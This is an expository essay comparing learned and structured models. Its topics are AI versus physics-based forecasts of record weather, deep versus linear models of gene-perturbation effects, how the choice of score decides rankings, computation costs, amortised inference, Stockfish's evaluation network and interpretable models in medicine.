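Learned models are much faster to run. They can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor, while a physics-based system needs a supercomputer, according to *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026). Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* attributes the speed to not having to run thousands of equations. Producing many forecasts still takes a lot of computing time. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) used more than 6,000 hours on Nvidia H100 processors to produce 12,500 fifteen-day forecasts with two learned models, or about half an hour per forecast.

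The learned models also depend on physics-based ones. Past weather observations don't cover every point on the globe, so ECMWF filled the gaps by running a physics-based model over past decades and correcting it with the observations that do exist. The result, a "reanalysis" called ERA5, is the main training data for GraphCast and its competitors. The first models that work directly from observations have begun to appear, but most learned models still start each forecast from an estimate of the current weather produced by a physics-based system. Their speed advantage therefore applies only to the forecast itself, because the physics-based system still has to run first.

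### Record-breaking weather

On ordinary days, learned models often forecast better than HRES. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for weather more extreme than anything in the training data. For each point on land and each calendar month, they took the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, and counted later values beyond those limits as records. The 2020 data contained 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, many of them from the same events at neighbouring points.

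On these records, HRES had smaller errors than the learned models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi at nearly all lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes). The gap was largest for forecasts a few days ahead. The learned models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and their underestimates grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. The same pattern appeared in 2018. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks essentially interpolate between past weather patterns and behave as if they had a soft cap near the old record, a limit that physical laws don't impose.

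The shortfall could also come from training on squared error. Suppose that, given Monday's weather, Thursday is equally likely to reach 36 °C or 42 °C, and the local record is 40 °C. A forecast of 39 °C has a squared error of 9 either way. A forecast of 42 °C has a squared error of 0 half the time and 36 the other half, which averages 18. Training on squared error therefore favors a forecast of 39 °C, below the record, even when the network's inputs contain enough information to work out that a record has a 50% chance. On record days this forecast is 3 degrees too low. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, point out that even a perfect forecast of the average can fall further short as one selects more extreme days, so the growing shortfall doesn't prove that a network has a cap.

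HRES runs a single simulation of one possible future, so its forecast isn't pulled toward an average. But this doesn't fully explain why it beats the network on record days. If HRES predicted 36 or 42 at random, its error on those days would be 0 half the time and 6 the other half, a root mean squared error of 4.2, which is worse than the network's 3. HRES must therefore either use better information about the coming weather or predict extremes more readily.

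Scoring only the record days rewards a forecaster for predicting extremes too often, because someone who forecasts a record every day is right on all of those days. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma. To check for this, Zhang and colleagues compared HRES and GraphCast on cases where both had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred, and HRES still did better.

Biegert and colleagues instead gave every model the same statistical recalibration. For each place, they used the outcomes that followed forecasts of different values to turn each forecast into a set of probabilities. If a record 42 °C follows half of all 39 °C forecasts, a forecast of 39 °C means a 50% chance of a record. They scored these probabilities on all days, with a penalty for probability placed on records that didn't occur. GraphCast now beat HRES for every variable, type of record and lead time they tested,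 on forecasts from the same year that Zhang and colleagues had used. These scores measure potential performance, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the recalibration to the same data they scored.

In a parallel study of 2022, HRES's errors were mainly false alarms, while the learned models' errors were mainly missed records. HRES was still the best there at short lead times, even after recalibration. So both explanations for its lead seem partly right.

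### Ensembles of forecasts

Weather services already deal with uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each start or develop slightly differently. If 10 of 50 forecasts predict a record, the forecast probability of a record is 20%. Learned models can now produce ensembles too. Zhang and colleagues expected these ensembles to have similar trouble with unprecedented weather. *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events* (Dumé, 2026) reported in June that the team had begun testing them.

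Wessel and colleagues published such a test in October 2026. They compared ECMWF's 50-member physics ensemble with two learned ones, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen (a version of a model called GenCast), on temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. They also included a corrected version of the physics ensemble. For each place and lead time, the correction uses six numbers fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019:

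- new average = a + b × ensemble average + a seasonal wave with two adjustable numbers
- new variance = c + d × ensemble variance

The correction is itself a small structured model, and anyone can read off how much it warms or widens a forecast.

The main score is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which applies the Brier score to every possible temperature threshold and adds up the results. Like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule. The improvements in the table are reductions in CRPS relative to the raw physics ensemble, for forecasts three days ahead. The share of missed records covers all lead times.

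| Forecast | Improvement in CRPS, all days | Improvement in Brier score, heat records | Records hotter than every member | Records observed for each one expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics ensemble | | | 39–45% | 1.48 |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 14% | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| WeatherGen | 17% | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 25% | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |

Both learned ensembles beat the raw physics ensemble at every lead time and threshold. During the July 2022 heatwave, the temperature in London exceeded all 50 physics forecasts issued 36 hours ahead and all 50 issued 12 hours ahead. The learned ensembles still assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the observed one.

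The correction closed about two thirds of the physics ensemble's gap to WeatherGen on the Brier score for records, and nearly 60% of its gap to WeatherNext 2. It closed the gap in missed records completely, but partly by spreading the forecasts too widely, and the corrected ensemble predicted about 39% more records than occurred. Six numbers per location therefore fixed much of the physics ensemble's weakness, but the learned models still had an advantage.

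### How far the reversal holds

Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year, and their result depends on which data the forecasts are scored against. They mainly used the analysis from which HRES starts its forecasts. It contains 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the physics ensemble beat both learned ones on the Brier score for records three days ahead, though not at some other lead times. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 showed the opposite pattern in 2020, beating the physics ensemble on ERA5 but doing badly on the HRES analysis. A learned model seems to learn the quirks of its training data, which improves its score if the test data share them.

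The learned models are still ahead when checked against thermometers, a more independent test, but by much less than in the table. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score for record temperatures by 10% three days ahead and by 19% three and a half days ahead. The learned ensembles missed 50–52% of station records, and the physics ensemble missed 62–63%.

Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the test to cold and wind records, scoring four learned ensembles mainly against ERA5. Two days ahead, all four beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records. Three also beat it on wind records, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. The learned ensembles' advantage generally shrank with lead time, and for heat it had fallen to between 2% and 10% after ten days.

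About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records two days ahead came from days without a record, when it gave a record a lower probability. For the three other models, the share was 54% to 58%. Avoiding false alarms is useful, but it is different from predicting the records that do occur. The learned models' lead grew for temperatures far beyond the old record, but only 28 cases lay beyond the most extreme threshold. The physics ensemble also forecast such cases about eight times as often as they occurred in ERA5, so part of the growing lead may come from a mismatch between the physics model's climate and ERA5's.

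Strong winds remain a weakness of learned models. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for a storm's position than the physics ensemble did for about 90% of 41 tropical cyclones in 2025. But FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate peak winds, and the physics ensemble's estimates were closer.

The evidence no longer supports the claim that physics-based models are generally better at forecasting record heat. It is weaker evidence about whether networks can extrapolate, because a model trained on the whole globe may have learned from similar conditions elsewhere. A temperature that breaks the record in London, for example, is ordinary in Madrid. Wessel and colleagues suggest testing extrapolation directly by removing extreme events from the training data and retraining.

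### Hybrid weather models

A hybrid model keeps some of the equations and learns the rest. In NeuralGCM, which Google researchers published in 2024, a physics solver calculates the large-scale movement of air, and a neural network estimates the effects of processes too small for the grid. This division makes sense because the approximate formulas for small processes are the least certain part of a physics-based model.

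NeuralGCM doesn't output temperature near the ground, so Wessel and colleagues tested its temperature forecasts for roughly 1.5 kilometres up, using 2020 data. It beat the physics ensemble except at the shortest lead times, when its ensemble members were too similar to one another. It also did better at most thresholds for extreme heat, but the difference was not statistically significant for records. Temperature is easier to forecast at that height than near the ground, so these scores can't be compared directly with those of WeatherNext 2. There is no evidence yet that keeping the equations makes a learned model better at forecasting records, although Zhang and colleagues consider hybrids promising for this.

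### Predicting how a cell responds to altered genes

Biologists can turn a gene's activity up or down with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, then measure the activity of the other genes by counting RNA molecules in single cells. This shows what the altered gene affects, which helps them find drug targets. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which form about 200 million pairs, so nobody can test every combination. Researchers have therefore trained large networks on data from millions of cells, hoping the networks would learn general biology and predict the results of experiments that nobody has run.

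Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested seven deep models against formulas that they made simple on purpose. In the first test, the models had to predict the effect of increasing the activity of two genes at once. The data covered 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the other half. The additive baseline needs only one line:

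activity after altering A and B = activity after altering A + activity after altering B − normal activity

Activities are on a logarithmic scale, so adding the changes multiplies the effects. If altering A doubles a third gene's activity and altering B triples it, the formula predicts that altering both will raise it sixfold. The formula uses no data on pairs, yet all seven deep models had substantially larger errors.

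Deep models should have their best chance of beating the additive formula where the effects of two genes don't simply add up, because the formula can't predict those cases. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 such interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene. They counted a model as predicting an interaction when its output was far from the additive sum. None of the deep models predicted interactions better than a baseline that always predicts normal activity. That baseline does surprisingly well because most interactions are "buffering", meaning that the combined effect is smaller than the sum, and any interaction it predicts is of that kind. The deep models also predicted mostly buffering. They rarely predicted that two genes would reinforce each other, and they were seldom right when they did.

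The second test was to predict the effect of altering one gene that had not been altered in training. Here the linear baseline is:

activity of gene i after altering gene j = bᵢ + gᵢ · W pⱼ

bᵢ is gene i's average activity across the training experiments. gᵢ is a list of ten numbers that summarises how gene i's activity varies across those experiments. pⱼ is the same kind of list for the altered gene, and W is a 10 by 10 table of weights, fitted by least squares with a small penalty on large values. The formula can handle a gene that nobody has altered before, as long as the experiments measured its activity. An even simpler baseline keeps only bᵢ, so it gives the same answer whichever gene is altered.

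None of the five deep models in this test consistently beat either baseline. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tried the linear formula with the lists of numbers that two of the large networks had learned for each gene. It predicted about as well as the networks themselves or better, but not consistently better than when it used lists calculated from the training data. The best method was a linear model whose pⱼ came from experiments that altered the same genes in a different type of cell. Data on altered cells seem to help much more than a huge collection of data on unaltered cells.

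The study has limits. It used four datasets, all from cancer cells, and mostly ran the networks with their default settings. The researchers did ask the makers of the networks to check the code.

### The dispute over how to score the predictions

Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systema* why a formula that gives the same answer for every gene is often hard to beat. Altering almost any gene can put a cell under stress or stop it dividing, so altered cells tend to differ from normal ones in the same way. In one dataset, 46% of altered cells were in the first phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of normal cells.

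The usual score is the correlation between the predicted and actual changes from normal activity. If every alteration shifts the same 500 genes through stress, plus 10 others that depend on which gene was altered, the average response captures the 500 and misses the 10. It scores well, but a biologist can't use it to learn what a particular gene does. On this score, the average beat all three deep models that Viñas Torné and colleagues tested, on all ten of their datasets.

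The deep models' losses are therefore weak evidence of how well they predict the effects specific to each gene. But their predictions also resembled the average, so a better scoring method wouldn't necessarily improve their results. Viñas Torné and colleagues used a framework that focuses on gene-specific effects and found that predicting responses to new alterations was substantially harder than the standard scores suggest. Some methods could partly recover the effects of altering groups of genes with related functions.

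*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) shows how much the choice of score can matter. With correlation across all genes, the average beat the deep model scGPT by 0.10, a statistically significant lead. With correlation across only the 20 genes that changed most, scGPT led by 0.04, which was not significant. The paper also uses a ranking score, which tests whether the prediction for an altered gene is closer to the real result for that gene than the predictions for other altered genes are. The average can only match chance on this score, because it predicts the same result for every altered gene. *Diversity by Design* (2025) similarly criticizes scores that reward averages, and proposes scores that give more weight to the genes that change.

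*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, testing 13 models on 25 datasets with 24 measures. Nearly every model had a correlation above 0.95 on most datasets when raw activity levels were compared, because most genes hardly change. Alterations with small effects looked easiest to predict on these measures, but alterations with large effects looked easiest when changes in activity were compared. A deep model called PerturbNet was best at identifying which genes change, both for new single genes and for pairs. The large pretrained networks made predictions that were skewed towards the average and underestimated how strongly genes reinforce each other. No method worked reliably on new types of cell.

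Other recent results point in both directions:

- *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) reports that its deep model beat the leading alternatives in every setting tested.
- *PerturbDiff* (2026) reports a deep model that led on nearly all measures on two large datasets and came second on a smaller one. Simpler methods that did well on one dataset often did badly on others.
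- *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.515 for a linear model and 0.460 for the best deep one. The linear model describes each gene with numbers from a language model, so it too relies on a large network.
- *The Delta Gap* (2026), from November, found that a simple linear baseline beat every deep variant it tested on a widely used dataset.

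*The Delta Gap* also estimates how much predictions could improve. A lookup method that copies the responses to the known alterations it ranks as most similar had a correlation of 0.211 with the true changes. If it always picked the alterations that were actually most similar, the correlation would be 0.592. The training data therefore allow much better predictions than current methods make.

Deep models now plausibly lead on large datasets and at identifying which genes change. For genes that nobody has altered before, simple formulas remain competitive, so a new deep model's result is weak evidence of progress if the model hasn't been compared with them. The simple formulas may be hard to beat mainly because the deep models are still poor, since a formula without interactions can't describe a cell well.

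### Why the choice of score matters

Both disputes involve a model that predicts something close to an average. Such a weather model scores poorly on Zhang and colleagues' test of record days, because a record is by definition far from the average, and this makes learned models look worse than physics-based ones. In genetics, altered cells have so much in common that predictions near the average score well on the usual correlation measure, which makes a trivial formula look better than learned models.

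In both fields, researchers reversed a ranking of models without retraining any of them, as Biegert and colleagues did with GraphCast and HRES. A score should therefore match the decision that the prediction will inform. A heat-warning service is accountable for false alarms as well as missed heatwaves, so it needs a proper score over all days. A laboratory choosing which gene to alter next needs to know whether a model can distinguish one gene's effects from another's, which a high correlation with the average response doesn't show.

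## What each kind of model costs to build and run

A weather simulator and an additive model are both structured, but the simulator needs a supercomputer for each forecast, while the additive model needs a few dozen additions. Large networks vary as widely in the computation they need. Besides design, fitting and prediction, a comparison should count the work of revising a model when the world changes.

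| Model | Design | Fitting | Each prediction | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive model | Choosing and cleaning the inputs | Seconds to minutes on a small table | Tens of additions | Refit it, or redraw one curve by hand |
| Weather simulator | Decades of physics and programming | Adjusting the approximate formulas | A supercomputer run | Rewrite the formula at fault |
| Tabular foundation model | Writing a generator of artificial tables, once for all users | A huge training run, once for all users | One pass through a large network | Supply a new table |
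| Language model | Little beyond a written instruction | A huge training run, once for all users | One pass for every token | A new instruction, or more training |

Which kind is easier to revise can depend on whether anyone knows what changed. Suppose the owner of the sprinkler installs a timer that turns it on every third day, whatever the season. In the 11-number network, the owner can change the two sprinkler probabilities to one third before the timer has run once, and leave the other nine numbers alone. A neural network trained on records from before the change has no weight that stands for the sprinkler's schedule, so it needs records from after the change. If nobody knows what changed, only that the predictions have been getting worse, someone has to find the false assumption in the structured model, while a TabPFN user can just replace last year's table with this year's.

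### The arithmetic for a million predictions

An additive model with 30 inputs looks up 30 values on its curves and adds them to the baseline, which takes about 60 simple operations. For each token, a language model does roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter. The active parameters are the ones used for that token, which in some models are only part of the total. With 10 billion active parameters, that comes to 20 billion operations per token. A written description of a loan applicant with 30 inputs might take 300 tokens, so one prediction would need 6 trillion operations, 100 billion times as many as the additive model needs.

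The gap in time and energy is much smaller. If the language model runs on a graphics processor that sustains 300 trillion operations per second and draws 700 watts, a million predictions take 20,000 seconds, or about five and a half hours, and use 3.9 kilowatt-hours. Erickson and colleagues found that an explainable boosting machine, the additive model here, takes 0.04 seconds per 1,000 predictions with default settings on eight ordinary processor cores, or 40 seconds per million. If the cores together draw 100 watts, the million predictions use about 0.001 kilowatt-hours. So the language model takes about 500 times as long and uses about 3,500 times as much energy.

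Sixty million operations should take a computer well under a second, so other work takes up nearly all of the 40 seconds. The benchmark averages eight copies of the model, each with terms for pairs of inputs as well as single inputs, and the software has to prepare the columns before it looks anything up.

At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the language model's million predictions cost $300. An expert who spends 80 hours on an additive model at $100 an hour costs $8,000. If the two models are equally accurate and nothing else matters, the expert's work pays for itself only after about 27 million predictions, which a large lender might make but a small clinic never will. If the language model first writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning per applicant, each prediction costs nearly eight times as much, and the break-even point falls to about 3.5 million predictions.

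### Measured times on tables

The times below are medians over the 51 TabArena datasets. The figures for TabPFN-3.5 come from Prior Labs, and the others from Erickson and colleagues. The last column scales up the prediction time.

| Model | Fitting, seconds per 1,000 rows | Predicting, seconds per 1,000 rows | A million predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 1.52 | 0.09 | 1.5 minutes |
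| Explainable boosting machine, default | 4.67 | 0.04 | 40 seconds |
| Explainable boosting machine, tuned and ensembled | 1,332 | 0.20 | 3.3 minutes |
| LightGBM, default | 1.96 | 0.14 | 2.3 minutes |
| LightGBM, tuned and ensembled | 417 | 2.64 | 44 minutes |
| RealMLP network, tuned and ensembled | 6,565 | 10.26 | 2.9 hours |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 1.83 | 0.44 | 7.3 minutes |
| TabPFN-3.5-Fast | 0.78 | 0.16 | 2.7 minutes |

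TabPFN ran on a high-end graphics processor, while the linear models, boosted trees and explainable boosting machines ran on eight processor cores. Fixed overheads inflate the time per row on small datasets. Default LightGBM takes 3.61 seconds per 1,000 training rows on the 36 smaller datasets and 0.29 seconds on the 15 larger ones, so the last column probably overstates the time for a real batch of a million.

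Most of the fitting time goes into tuning. Trying 200 settings for an explainable boosting machine takes about 22 minutes per 1,000 rows, three times as long as for LightGBM. TabPFN-3.5 needs no tuning and is ready in under two seconds, which makes it about 700 times faster than the tuned explainable boosting machine, and it is also more accurate. Fitting TabPFN-3.5 only means processing the table and storing the results. The timing includes nine such rounds to match the benchmark's procedure, though an ordinary user needs only one. The default explainable boosting machine predicts 11 times faster than TabPFN-3.5, and on cheaper hardware.

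TabPFN's advantage in fitting shrinks on very large tables, because the network compares training rows with one another. Above about 128,000 rows, its running time grows with the square of the number of rows. In Prior Labs' tests of the previous version, TabPFN-3, one pass over a million rows took about 107 seconds on an H100 processor. By default, TabPFN combines eight passes, which would take about 14 minutes. The stored results take up 7 gigabytes per pass, or 56 gigabytes in all. By comparison, an additive model with 30 curves of 250 steps each consists of 7,500 numbers, about 60 kilobytes, however many rows it was fitted to. The small networks and sets of trees that imitate TabPFN on one dataset don't need its stored results, and they answer in less than a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

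The table does not include the time needed to explain predictions. An explainable boosting machine computes each input's contribution to make a prediction, so the explanation requires no extra computation. For TabPFN-3, a SHAP explanation takes 1.08 seconds per row when the training table has 200,000 rows and 500 columns, even after a 120-fold speed-up. At that rate, explaining a million decisions would take twelve and a half days. Businesses may also have to pay a fee, because the free licence for TabPFN-3.5's weights forbids commercial use in production.

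### Why a small model can be hard to find

In the 216-dataset study, Billa and colleagues gave every method one processor core and at most 300 seconds for its final fit. Optimal sparse trees took roughly 100 times as long to fit as ordinary greedy trees. Symbolic regression used the full 300 seconds by design, since it can always try another formula. Longer runs on a sample of the datasets did not make it more accurate. Ordinary linear regression was among the fastest methods, because a direct formula gives its best weights.

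A neural network has far more numbers to set than a tree, but these numbers, called weights, can all change gradually. One backward calculation through the network shows, for every weight at once, whether a small increase would raise or lower the error. This takes only a few times as long as a prediction, even in a network with a million weights. Training can also stop once the weights work well, without proof that no better set exists.

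A question in a decision tree is either present or absent, so it can't be adjusted in small steps. Suppose there are 30 yes/no inputs, and every branch asks the same number of questions without repeating one. With two questions per branch there are 25,230 possible trees, and with three there are 15.5 billion. With four, each tree contains only 15 questions, but there are about 4 × 10²¹ possible trees. A greedy procedure builds one of these 15-question trees after scoring 416 candidate questions. An optimal search also has to prove that no other tree is better, which takes time even though it can discard most of them in large groups.

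Formulas raise the same difficulty, since the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length. Symbolic regression also has to test each candidate on every row, which makes the search especially slow on large tables.

Even a linear model is harder to fit when it can use only a few inputs. Fitting weights to all 30 inputs is one calculation, but finding the best model with exactly five could mean comparing 142,506 sets of inputs. Keeping the five largest weights from the full model may give the wrong set, because correlated inputs share their weight. The lasso avoids the search by adding a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. It doesn't guarantee the best five inputs, but Billa and colleagues found it about as quick as ordinary linear regression. Much of the extra computation therefore comes from requiring the best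 small model, and an approximate one often needs little.

### Amortised inference, step by step

A structured model can also be slow to use after fitting, because exact inference is impractical in many networks and simulators. Amortised inference does most of the computation before the first question arrives. The sprinkler network is small enough to show how it works:

1. Simulate. Run the model forwards to generate 100,000 artificial days. For each day, draw a season, then the sprinkler and the rain, then wetness and slipperiness, using the 11 probabilities.
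2. Make exercises. Show a neural network whether each day's pavement is slippery, and hide whether the sprinkler is on.
3. Train. Adjust the network's weights to lower the log loss of its guesses. About 40,100 of the days are slippery, and the sprinkler is on in about 22,500 of those. The guess with the lowest loss is therefore 22,500 / 40,100, or 0.56, the same answer as the exact calculation gave.
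4. Answer. For a real day, feed in the observation and read off the probability after one pass. No further simulation is necessary.

If different training examples hide different variables, one network can learn to answer many questions. The method needs only a simulator that runs forwards. A health service could therefore use it to estimate an infection rate from daily case counts, given an epidemic model that computes the counts from the rate. Prior Labs does the simulation and training for TabPFN once, and each user then only runs the trained network on their own data.

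The main alternative, repeated sampling, starts again for every case. Its simplest form runs the simulator until enough runs match the evidence. Getting 1,000 matches takes about 2,500 runs when the evidence is a slippery pavement, but a billion when the evidence appears in one run in a million. Markov chain Monte Carlo takes less computation. It starts from one possible explanation, changes it slightly many times, and tends to keep the changes that fit the evidence better. It can still need thousands of steps per case.

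If sampling takes 10,000 runs per case and amortised training takes 10 million, amortised inference uses less computation overall after 1,000 cases, not counting the computation needed to train the network itself. A hospital that analyses scans every day would soon pass that number, but a geologist studying a single earthquake would do better to sample. The geologist could also improve a sampled answer by running the program for longer, which isn't possible with a trained network.

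### When the simulator is wrong

Both methods inherit the simulator's false assumptions. For example, the 11-number network leaves out winter ice. If ice makes dry pavement slippery 40% of the time in winter and the simulator assumes 5%, the simulator implies an 86% chance of rain on a slippery winter day, when the true chance is 61%. A neural network trained on the simulated days learns to answer 86%, and repeated sampling from the simulator also gives 86%.

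Amortised inference has a further weakness when the real evidence is unlike anything in the simulations. In the sprinkler model, the pavement is never wet without rain or a running sprinkler. If a burst pipe wets it when there is neither, repeated sampling finds no matching run, which is a clear sign that the model lacks a cause. The neural network still outputs a probability, which may be close to 0 or 1, although nothing in its training determined what that probability should be. A user can catch some of these errors by simulating new data from the network's answer and checking whether they resemble the real observations.

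A broader simulator makes such surprises rarer. For TabPFN-3, Prior Labs trained the network to extrapolate by adding artificial tables in which the test rows lie outside the range of the training rows. Amortised inference reduces the computation needed for each prediction, but the network needs more training whenever the simulator changes, while a sampling program can use the new simulator immediately.

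### A small network inside a chess program

A traditional chess program has two parts written by people, a search and an evaluation. The search looks ahead through possible moves and replies, assuming each side picks its best option. It skips lines that cannot affect the choice. For example, if one reply to a move wins the queen, the search usually doesn't need to examine the other replies. The evaluation scores each position where the search stops. For decades, programmers wrote the scoring rules by hand, giving points for pieces, pawn structure and king safety.

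Stockfish, the strongest chess program, kept its search but replaced its evaluation with a neural network. Stockfish's announcement of version 14 calls the network "efficiently updatable". Its developers improved it with the makers of a rival program, Leela Chess Zero. The network's first layer adds up a list of weights for each piece on its square. Most moves change only one or two pieces, so the program can update the sum instead of recomputing it. When a knight moves, for example, the program subtracts the weights for the old square and adds those for the new one. This makes the network fast enough to score millions of positions on an ordinary processor.

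According to its release notes, Stockfish 16.1 dropped the handwritten evaluation completely and added a second network for quick evaluations. It gained up to 27 Elo points over its predecessor, although other changes contributed. Stockfish's developers estimate that version 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14 with about the same quality.

Stockfish's evaluation became harder to read when a neural network replaced its hand-written rules. A programmer could once look up how many points Stockfish gave for a pawn's position, but now only the search has rules that a person can follow. To revise the evaluation, developers now redesign and retrain the network instead of rewriting rules. The network's architecture was in its eighth version in Stockfish 16.1 and, according to Stockfish's notes, had reached its sixteenth in Stockfish 19.

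In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind trained transformers of up to 270 million parameters to reproduce Stockfish 16's judgements in a single pass, without search. This resembles amortised inference, except that the networks learn from a search program instead of a simulator. The next table gives the transformers' rating and engine ratings from April 2026, both taken from *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). It also includes results from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), which tested one network with and without search.

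| Player | Search | Elo | Rating scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | yes | 3652 | computer matches |
| Leela Chess Zero | yes | 3444 | computer matches |
| DeepMind's transformer | no | 2895 | fast online games |
| Self-play network | no | 1658 | the project's own |
| The same self-play network | 100,000 searches per move | 3251 | the project's own |

Ratings can be subtracted only if they are on the same scale. The 2895 rating is grandmaster level, but DeepMind's researchers say this holds only against humans. Their largest model did not fully match Stockfish 16, and they call their models "impractical in terms of speed" for computer tournaments.

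If the transformer takes a position as 80 tokens, one pass requires roughly 2 × 270 million parameters × 80 tokens, or 43 billion operations. Scoring each of 30 legal moves separately requires about 1.3 trillion. If a small network like Stockfish's needs 100,000 operations per position, it could evaluate about 13 million positions with the same 1.3 trillion operations.

DeepMind's researchers acknowledge that Leela's networks play better without search than their own and take little compute to run, because of design choices specific to chess. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of them, BT4, won all five games against a human rated above 2100 with a single pass per move. A large network can also recognise facts about a position that a search cannot look far enough ahead to find. The 240-million-parameter network in *Mastering Chess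 with a Transformer Model* (2024) found the only drawing move in a fortress, a position in which the weaker side can hold out indefinitely.

In the self-play project, search raised even a good network's rating by 1,593 points, and the strongest setting took less than five seconds per move on one consumer graphics card. The gains diminished, with the last tenfold increase in search adding only 137 points. A smaller network trained to imitate the first reached 2873 with 100,000 searches, while the original reached about 3114 with a tenth as many, so a better evaluation helped more than a tenfold increase in search.

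## Whether structured models stay understandable as they grow

Being able to read a model is useful only if someone learns something from reading it. People have found dangerous faults in small models by reading them. Researchers disagree about whether a structured form would still help in a model large enough to represent much of the world.

### Faults in the pneumonia model

The pneumonia case that Lipton retells dates from the mid-1990s, when researchers tried to predict which patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate models the researchers tried. On one dataset the networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method, which learned readable rules, produced the rule that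 asthma lowers the risk of death. It found this pattern because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same asthma pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as removing the asthma column and retraining, but they rejected the networks because the networks might also have learned harmful patterns that nobody knew to look for. If pregnant women had received extra care, for example, a network might have recommended sending them home. The researchers chose logistic regression, where they could correct the asthma pattern by changing one weight.

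Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the original datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs. The model had one term for each input and ten for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.843 for logistic regression, so on this table the readable model lost no accuracy to either. Asthma still lowered the predicted risk. The other plots revealed further problems:

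- Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the risk, perhaps because these patients received earlier or more aggressive care too.
- The heart-rate curve had an odd shape. The records gave a heart rate of zero for 91% of patients and contained no rates between 40 and 120. Apparently zero meant "normal".
- The risk jumped at ages 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an error in the model.

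An editor can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't change the average score. Choosing the right replacement is harder because few patients with asthma went without intensive care. A doctor has to supply their risk of dying from pneumonia without that care, since it can't be estimated from the data. Other terms, such as the one for wheezing, may also contain part of the same pattern.

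Testing the model on held-out patients would not have revealed the problem, because the held-out patients with asthma had also received intensive care. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) points out that the unedited model is correct for a health insurer, which wants to predict deaths under the care patients actually receive. The model needs repair only before a hospital uses it to decide on treatment.

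### Experiments with users

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether a readable model helps ordinary people make decisions, whereas Caruana and colleagues were experts looking for faults. They recruited 3,800 people online for four experiments. Most participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with the help of a linear model. The researchers randomly varied whether the model used two inputs or eight, and whether participants could see its formula. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so any difference between these groups came from how the model looked.

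In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each test apartment, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-input formula guessed the model's output most accurately. The formula is simple enough to apply mentally, since it adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. But these people followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box, even though the model was more accurate than they were on typical apartments.

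The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's price was much too high because the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The later experiments were designed to find out why.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the formula on correcting the price |
|---|---|---|---|
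| 1 | 1,250 | | less correction |
| 2 | 750 | prices divided by ten, to match typical American prices | less correction |
| 3 | 1,000 | participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model | no significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | half the participants saw a warning about unusual apartments | less correction without the warning, no significant difference with it |

The warning in the fourth experiment was only that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. That was enough to remove the difference, so the formula had probably distracted people from the apartment itself. In an analysis they had not planned, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also found that people who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's output than people who saw no formula.

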